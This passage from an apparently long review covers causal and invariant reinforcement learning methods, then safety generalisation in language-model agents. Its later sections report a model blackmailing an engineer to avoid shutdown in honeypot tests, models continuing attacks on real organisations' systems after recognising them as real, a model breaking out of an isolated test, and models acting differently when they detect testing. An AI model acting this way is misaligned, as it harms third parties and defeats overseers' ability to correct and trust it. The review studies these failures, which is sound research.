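4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state that the original action would produce in the altered state.
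5. Train the policy with Soft Actor-Critic on the mixture of real and altered records.

For step 3, the algorithm compares the original record with the others and picks the one with the highest ratio of squared difference in the chosen component to total squared difference in the other components. Suppose a state consists of brightness, traffic and the car's own speed, and the original record is (1, 1, 0.5), a busy day. If the chosen component is brightness, an evening record of (0, 0, 0.5) has a ratio of 1, an evening record of (0, 0, 0.9) has a ratio of 0.86, and another daytime record with the same brightness has a ratio of 0. The algorithm therefore picks the first evening record and copies its brightness into the original, which gives (0, 1, 0.5), a busy evening that the agent never encountered.

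The model in step 4 contains a matrix of zeros and ones that specifies which parts of the state and action affect each part of the prediction. A penalty on the number of ones encourages the model to drop unnecessary inputs. Without the penalty, the model might use darkness instead of traffic to predict what happens on a busy evening. The penalty does not guarantee that the model keeps the right input, because if two inputs were interchangeable in the training data, a model that kept the wrong one would be just as sparse and accurate.

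The method also assumes that the confounder does not affect the reward, which is false in the bandit. A model fitted to records from γ = 1 predicts a reward of X₂ + 0.5X₁ for action 0, and it applies the same formula after a swap. A policy trained on the altered records would then keep using the cue, unless the penalty were strong enough to remove X₁ from the model.

### Results on the eight tasks

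Ding and colleagues compared RSC-SAC with standard Soft Actor-Critic and six other methods on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. For the test, they changed or reversed the correlation. They scaled every reward so that standard training scores 1.00 under the training conditions.

| Task | What went together in training | Standard, after the shift | Best of the six others, after the shift | RSC-SAC, after the shift | RSC-SAC, training conditions |
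|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Daylight and traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | The other car's position and aggressive driving | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians and green lights | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Vehicle type and speed | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Cube colour and position | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Cube position and plate position | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
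| Wipe | Shape of the dirt and cube position | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Handle height and door distance | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score on every task after the shift, and it lost at most 0.08 under the training conditions. Its weakest results after the shift were on Door and Stack, where the robot needs both of the correlated features. Two of the other methods, which trained on states with random noise, often did worse than standard training. On Crossing, for example, the version with Gaussian noise scored 0.47, while standard training scored 0.81. This fits the argument that small, unstructured disturbances do not include the change that matters.

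The causal model was at least as important as the swap. On Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the matrix, to 0.41 without the prediction model and to 0.66 without the component that imitates the confounder. Adding only sparsity to standard training improved results when one of the correlated features was irrelevant, but not when both mattered. The method worked when 20% to 70% of the records were altered. At 1% the policy gained no robustness, and above 80% it did badly even under the training conditions.

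All the tests used lists of at most 110 numbers, not images, which Ding and colleagues leave to future work. They acknowledge that a swap can break a true causal link. For instance, if the robot is holding a cube, changing only the cube's position produces a state in which the cube hangs in the air beside the gripper. The swap can only use values that occur somewhere in the data, so if an agent trained entirely in daylight, the swap could not create evening scenes for it.

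None of the comparison methods trained on several environments with different values of the confounder. The results therefore show that RSC-SAC beats other methods that train on a single environment, but not that it does as well as training on environments that really vary. An agent trained on a few busy evenings might have done as well with a simpler algorithm.

### Guessing the environments

Sometimes the data contain the necessary variation, but nobody recorded which environment each record came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed recovering a useful division from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

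1. Train a *reference model* on the merged data in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the data into two groups so that the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible. The measure is the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM).
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model with an invariant method.

On the coloured digits, the reference model relies on colour. The most damaging division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first group and incorrectly for every image in the second, so the invariant method has to reject it. Shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both groups, because the designers flipped labels and chose colours independently.

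EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environment labels and 13.8% for pooling. EIIL did better because its groups differ from each other far more than the original environments do. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that dividing data this way makes invariant learning possible even when the data come from only one of the coloured-digit environments.

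EIIL also worked on a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. It raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. A method that was given the combinations reached 84.6% on the worst one. In a test on toxic online comments, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 61.6% to 67.0%. But Creager and colleagues tuned every method in that test on validation data that identified the groups, so the procedure still used some group labels.

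EIIL depends on the reference model using the false cue. To test this, Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with true environment labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor and ordinary training succeeds. The reference model then relies on shape, and EIIL failed because its groups made shape look unreliable. EIIL worked at every level of label noise when they supplied a reference model that used only colour, but this requires knowing the false cue in advance.

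Dividing the data into groups also requires some records that are exceptions to the correlation the confounder produces. The driving data of Ding and colleagues contain no exceptions to the link between brightness and traffic, so no division could make that link differ between groups.

### Why merged data alone are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can, in general, find the invariant features from merged data without further assumptions or information. Their counterexample again uses digits with a shape and a colour, and compares two ways the data could have arisen.

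| Source of the data | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments merged equally | 75% | 85% |

Shape is the invariant feature in process A and colour in process B, but the merged data from the two processes are identical, including how often both features match the label (63.75%) and how often neither does (3.75%). Any algorithm that receives only these data must return the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong for at least one, no matter how much data it has. Environment labels make the invariant feature easy to find, because it is the one whose match rate stays the same across environments.

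Lin and colleagues then built both data sets and measured accuracy after the unstable correlation reversed.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL assumes that the feature easiest for an ordinary model to use is the false cue. When colour was the reliable feature, this assumption made EIIL perform much worse than training on the pooled data. Its success on the original coloured digits is therefore evidence that the assumption holds there, but a developer with a new data set cannot check the assumption from the pooled data.

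*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a related argument for graphs such as molecules. In its example, merging two environments makes the causal and spurious parts of each graph equally predictive of the label. Two existing methods for inferring environments, MoleOOD and GIL, performed worse than ordinary training in its tests.

### Information that can replace labels

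The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose is an additional variable Z, recorded with each example, such as the time or place. Their method learns a rule that assigns examples to environments on the basis of Z alone. At the same time it trains a shared predictor, and separate predictors for each inferred environment. The objective is

prediction error + λ · (error of the shared predictor − error of the separate predictors, summed over the environments).

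The assignment rule is trained to increase the second term by finding groups in which the same features require different predictions. The shared predictor is trained to reduce that term by using only features that predict equally well in all the groups.

Z has to meet two conditions. Once the invariant features are known, Z must provide no further information about the target. And for every false feature, there must be some way to divide the data using Z so that the feature's relationship to the target differs between the groups. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the method selects the right features if both conditions hold and fails if either does not. The proofs cover selecting individual features and linear combinations of them, but not the features of a deep network.

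The first condition rules out any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the target. It also rules out freely assigning each example to a group, as EIIL does, because the assignment can depend on the target. Hospital records often include admission dates, which could reveal a change in the doctors' treatment rule. But if care also improved over the same years for unrecorded reasons, the date would predict survival directly and violate the condition.

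In a simulation with time as Z, a true feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while a false one matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second. In the worst test environment, accuracy was 57.3% for pooling, 16.8% for EIIL, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM with the true division into environments.

The results on real data were more modest. For predicting house prices, Z was the year of construction, and the researchers normalized prices within each year so that the year would not predict them directly. After training on houses built up to 1950, ZIN had an average squared error of 0.33 on newer houses, compared with 0.48 for pooling. On photographs of faces, where smiling correlated with gender in training, worst-case accuracy depended heavily on the choice of Z. It was 47.6%, the same as for pooling, when Z was one annotation, such as whether the person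 looks young, and 67.3% when Z was seven annotations. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

These experiments all involve prediction from fixed data. Developers applying the idea to an agent would also have to account for changes in its policy, because those changes can make time predictive of the reward.

### Imitation without environment labels

Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, train an agent to imitate an expert without recording which environment, or domain, each demonstration came from. One network extracts a state representation from the observation and a second network extracts the remaining "noise". A third network reconstructs the observation from the two. Training combines three objectives:

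1. The state and the noise should share as little information as possible.
2. Together they should be enough to reconstruct the observation.
3. The state should stay the same when the noise changes.

For the third objective, the method repeatedly changes the noise slightly in the direction that most alters the extracted state, and reconstructs an observation each time. It then penalizes the difference between the states extracted from the original and final observations. The policy takes only the extracted state as input. It learns through GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and uses the classifier's output as the reward.

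The tests included two pendulum tasks and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers added three false readings, computed from three true ones with a random matrix that was different in every domain. They also added noise to those three true readings so that the agent would be more likely to rely on the false ones. A fourth test used an Atari game with the screen rotated by a different amount in each domain. Jabri and colleagues report that their method achieved higher returns in unseen domains than five alternatives, two of which had access to the domain labels.

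The method does not need the labels, but it still needs variation between domains. The agent received demonstrations from five domains and practised in varied ones. If the matrix had been the same in all of them, the false readings would have consistently predicted the expert's actions, and an agent learning by imitation would have had no reason to treat them as noise.

### Asking an expert

An agent that has learned the wrong goal might still avoid harm if it noticed an unfamiliar situation and asked for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). An agent trained there with the coin at the end of every level later runs past coins in other places. The researchers trained a second agent, with coins in random places, as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

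The first set of rules made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. Across 1,000 test levels, every rule in this set increased the reward, even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in an unusual place.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a model that scores how much an observation differs from those in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well, and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because they came throughout the level, including before the agent reached the coin.

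To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers in the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the image asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent had never needed the coin to earn its reward, so its features apparently did not represent the coin at all, and a detector that relies on those features cannot detect that the coin has moved.

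Some changes cannot be detected from observations alone, even with perfect features. In the bandit, X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution at γ = 1 and γ = −1, so no observation looks unusual after the cue reverses. The agent can detect the change only from its rewards, which it receives after acting.

Asking for help also shifts the need for varied environments from the agent to the expert, which in this experiment had trained on the levels the agent lacked. A human supervisor could take the expert's place, but Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for taking up a supervisor's time, so the experiment does not show how often asking would be worth that time.

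### Worst cases that fit the records

Some recent work on causal reinforcement learning still relies on several environments. For example, a feature-selection study in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses four training domains. Other work assumes that the data are confounded and considers the worst case.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns from a demonstrator who can see more than it can. In one test, the demonstrator plays Pong with a full view of the screen, while the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better to the learner than they are.

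Their method, Causal DQN, calculates a lower bound L(s, x) on the return from taking action x in state s. Let p be the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose x in that state. The records show what followed in those cases. What x would have done in the other cases is unknown, so the method assumes the worst:

L(s, x) = p · (average recorded reward + δ · average value of the recorded next states) + (1 − p) · (lowest possible reward + δ · value of the worst state).

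Here δ discounts future rewards, and the value of a state is the highest bound among its actions. In practice, the algorithm estimates the worst state by sampling states at random and taking the lowest value. Li and colleagues report that Causal DQN consistently outperformed standard DQN on twelve Atari games with hidden confounders. In Pong, standard DQN did not learn to play effectively from the masked recordings.

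A safe lower bound does not always identify the better action. In the invented hospital, half of the patients got the stronger drug, and 75% of them survived, compared with 84% of the others. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the bound is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 without it. Both bounds are correct, since 82.5% would survive if everyone got the drug and 75% if nobody did. But a policy that maximizes the bound would withhold the drug, the same mistake that results from ordinary training.

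*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses similar bounds for tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control. It turns the bounds into extra rewards that guide an agent as it learns from its own actions. The confounded records then influence only where the agent explores, and the agent can correct for their errors through its own experience. A hospital cannot use this approach as freely, because the agent would have to try treatments on patients to discover that the records were misleading.

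## Language-model agents trained on many tasks

A language-model agent uses software tools as well as writing text, so it can search a website, edit a file or book a flight. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, which they can now generate by the thousand. A shortage of environments therefore seems unlikely, but even in a very large collection, one feature can be the same in every task.

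### What an environment contains

In language-model research, an environment consists of a task, the tools the agent may use, and a grader that assigns the reward. A flight-booking environment might include a database of flights, tools for searching and booking, and a program that checks whether the right booking is in the database at the end. The agent sees only what the tools return, not the database itself.

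Some environments give the model no tools. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a text template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that checks the answers. One of its environments asks the model to sort a list of numbers. It can generate unlimited lists, each of which corresponds to a level of a game.

If a thousand *task environments* of this kind all share a feature, they still count as one environment in the causal sense with respect to that feature, like the mazes with the cheese always in one corner. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes the related point that adding tasks inside one fixed world does not generally train an agent to adapt to worlds with other rules.

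### How developers assemble them

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 task environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematics and logic puzzles. Many of them use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. For instance, a program can make a Sudoku puzzle by hiding cells of a completed grid, and can check an answer against the rules without solving the puzzle. The researchers also tried having leading language models write the environments, but found it hard to keep the quality high without human help.

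Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, automated most of the work and produced 1,978 task environments with 19,822 tools. Their system builds each one in four steps:

1. Take a theme from the published description of a real software service, a tool's documentation or an industrial product plan.
2. Send an agent to search the web for data on the theme and store what it finds as a database.
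3. Have a second agent write tools for the database, along with tests, and keep the tools that run and pass more than half of their tests.
4. Generate tasks with answers that a program or a written rubric can check.

One way to generate a task is to start from its solution. The system picks a chain of tools in which later tools can use the output of earlier ones, runs the chain and records the result. A language model then writes a request that this result would satisfy, without naming the tools.

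Both groups pool the experience from all their task environments to train one policy. Zeng and colleagues keep a separate record for each environment, but only to set its difficulty. When the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems it currently gets in an environment, the generator moves up a level.

### Scores on unfamiliar tasks

To measure the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 task environments and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others, with each collection including the smaller ones. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the training setup was otherwise identical. All four models did better on 2,500 problems from the 50 unseen environments each time the collection grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the volume of data does not explain the improvement.

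A separate experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had stopped producing gains. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing time. The problems in the two training runs differed in content and difficulty as well as variety.

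Dong and colleagues trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 task environments and tested them on four sets of tool-use tasks from outside benchmarks. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. Half of the increase came from the web search set, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment helped equally.

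The kind of training task also matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 synthetic problems from four task environments. The model did better on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems, although both were trained on code.

These are gains in capability. A model that has practised with more kinds of tools will probably handle an unfamiliar one better, whatever cues it relies on. As in CoinRun, only a test on tasks where following the false cue and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour could show that training had stopped the model from relying on that cue.

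### A possible false cue in BabyAI

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) comes closest to such a test. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on one of five task environments at a time and tested them on all five. Scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger in the training environment, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 in the other four.

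The worst result by far was on the shopping site WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI, a grid world. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. From reading the agents' transcripts, Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions without it. If so, the list was a cue that worked throughout training but was missing in WebShop.

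Their other scores fit this explanation less well.

| Test environment | 3B, before | 3B, after BabyAI | 7B, before | 7B, after BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.30 | 28.36 | 28.59 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 23.66 | 22.63 | 31.19 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 14.50 | 16.75 | 33.63 | 39.25 |
| AlfWorld | 13.19 | 4.50 | 26.56 | 28.13 |

None of these four environments provides a list, yet the larger model improved on two of them, and the smaller model nearly doubled its WebShop score after the same training. Dependence on the list may partly explain the results, but something specific to the larger model and WebShop must also contribute. Training on BabyAI with the list present in only half of the episodes would directly test the effect of this dependence.

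### Safety training without tools

A clearer case of missing variation comes from Anthropic's tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization, with a goal and access to tools such as email. The model then gets a chance to serve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Tests that offer such a temptation are called honeypots. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

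*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, traces this largely to a gap in the safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the environments that taught them to avoid harm were conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents.

The researchers tested the effect of variety by training copies of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 on different mixtures of environments. The original environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, with little or no *system prompt*, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. The altered versions kept the user's request unchanged and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request,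 and a human user was always present, so the altered environments still looked quite unlike the honeypots.

Models trained on a mixture of original and altered environments improved faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant" when describing the experiment, but write in their introduction that the altered environments reduced misalignment substantially. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the results can't show which change helped.

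The result has a natural causal reading, although Kutasov and colleagues do not give it. If developers typically use tool tasks to teach competence and conversations to teach restraint, their choice of data is a confounder that determines both whether tools are present and whether refusing earns a reward. A model could learn to be careful only when it has no tools. Adding useless tools to harmful requests would weaken the link between tools and the reward for refusing, much as randomizing the traffic weakens the link between traffic and daylight.

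Kutasov and colleagues favour a different account, in which the model never learned how to behave in such situations and reverts to what it learned in *pretraining*, the earlier stage when it learned to predict ordinary text. That text includes science fiction about badly behaved AI. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and that training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour. They also argue that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem, because behaviour kept improving during it. However, the reinforcement learning in that experiment used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence of how training on ordinary tool tasks affects behaviour.

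The researchers' experiments with written examples provide the strongest evidence against tools being the decisive cue. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of honeypot runs on average before they trained it further on different sets of example transcripts.

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Scenarios like the honeypots, with the model behaving well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
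| Similar scenarios, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user about an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The first set closely matched the test but helped little. The advice conversations contained no tools, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data that matched the test. When the researchers skipped the step where a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the examples therefore mattered more here than whether they included tools.

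Training on the matching scenarios lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots but did not improve results on a broader, held-out automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A later post on its alignment blog nevertheless describes concerning behaviour in newly invented simulations, so a perfect score on this test does not rule out misbehaviour in other settings.

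### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Other developers' models show a similar gap between conversation and action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on the same 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a version without tools and versions with them. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data without authorization.

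| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on a request refused in chat | The same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The third column averages over three kinds of system prompt, one of which contained the reminders. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

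The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because the requests with tools also named the tools to use, while the chat versions did not. A model may be responding to the more specific instruction. Gupta and colleagues also didn't vary the models' training, so a lack of tools in safety training could explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish it as the cause.

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safety can fail to generalize even without a false cue, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than competent behaviour does. When a drone's destination moves by a metre, for example, the shortest route barely changes, but the safest route may switch to the other side of a restricted area.

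They make this precise with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. For a class of linear control problems, they prove that the function from the task to the best controller can have a far larger constant when the controller must also withstand disturbances. If tasks vary in three independent ways and the constant doubles, the training tasks must be twice as close together in each direction to guarantee the same worst-case error from nearby examples. This takes roughly eight times as many tasks.

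Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents, including a simulated drone and a language model that handled customer records, to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably less well. These agents learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might give different results.

If a false cue is responsible, a few tasks that break the correlation should help a lot, as 2% of levels did in CoinRun. If safety is inherently harder to generalize, progress should be slow no matter which tasks developers choose. The small gain from adding unused tools does not show which explanation is correct.

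### Exercises and the real world

All the task environments described here are also exercises, and developers cannot easily vary this. The customers are invented, the databases are copies, and mistakes harm nobody. An agent could therefore learn behavior that is acceptable only in an exercise.

The reward would not correct this. Suppose an agent gains 1 by completing a task and causes harm of size H if the system it acts on is real. If the system is real with probability p, the agent should continue only if pH is less than 1. With H = 1,000, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough reason to stop. But in training p is always zero, so an agent earns the same reward however much weight it gives to real harm, unless the grader penalizes actions that would be harmful outside the exercise.

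*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model with this ability could be careful in tests and careless elsewhere, or the reverse. A model could also mistake the real world for a test.

Events in 2026 provided a few examples of that error. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The exercises asked the models to break into a fictional target, and the prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. They actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

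Three models were involved, and their written reasoning took different courses:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued each time. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and went ahead.
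- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then found evidence that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models had explicit but false information about their situation and a task that consisted of attacking a target, so it was arguably reasonable for them to take the target for a simulation. Anthropic adds that the prompt should have specified which systems were off limits. Years of exercises may have taught the older models to treat everything as an exercise, but this is an inference, and Anthropic does not describe the incidents as a case of missing variation.

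The false prompt explains well how the attacks began, but less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the target was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed, and plans more training in this area. The newest model behaved better, but this is weak evidence of progress because it comes from one run in a different scenario.

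Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the scenarios in a properly sealed network, with and without the false statement, while varying the signs that a target is real. If a model stops whenever the prompt is accurate, the false statement probably misled it. If it continues despite an accurate prompt and clear signs of a real target, training is the more likely cause. Researchers could also train agents in these scenarios and reward them for stopping. The training would vary how real a system looks, which may be enough if the agent cannot tell imitation systems from real ones. Otherwise, the agent could still learn to stop only in the imitations.
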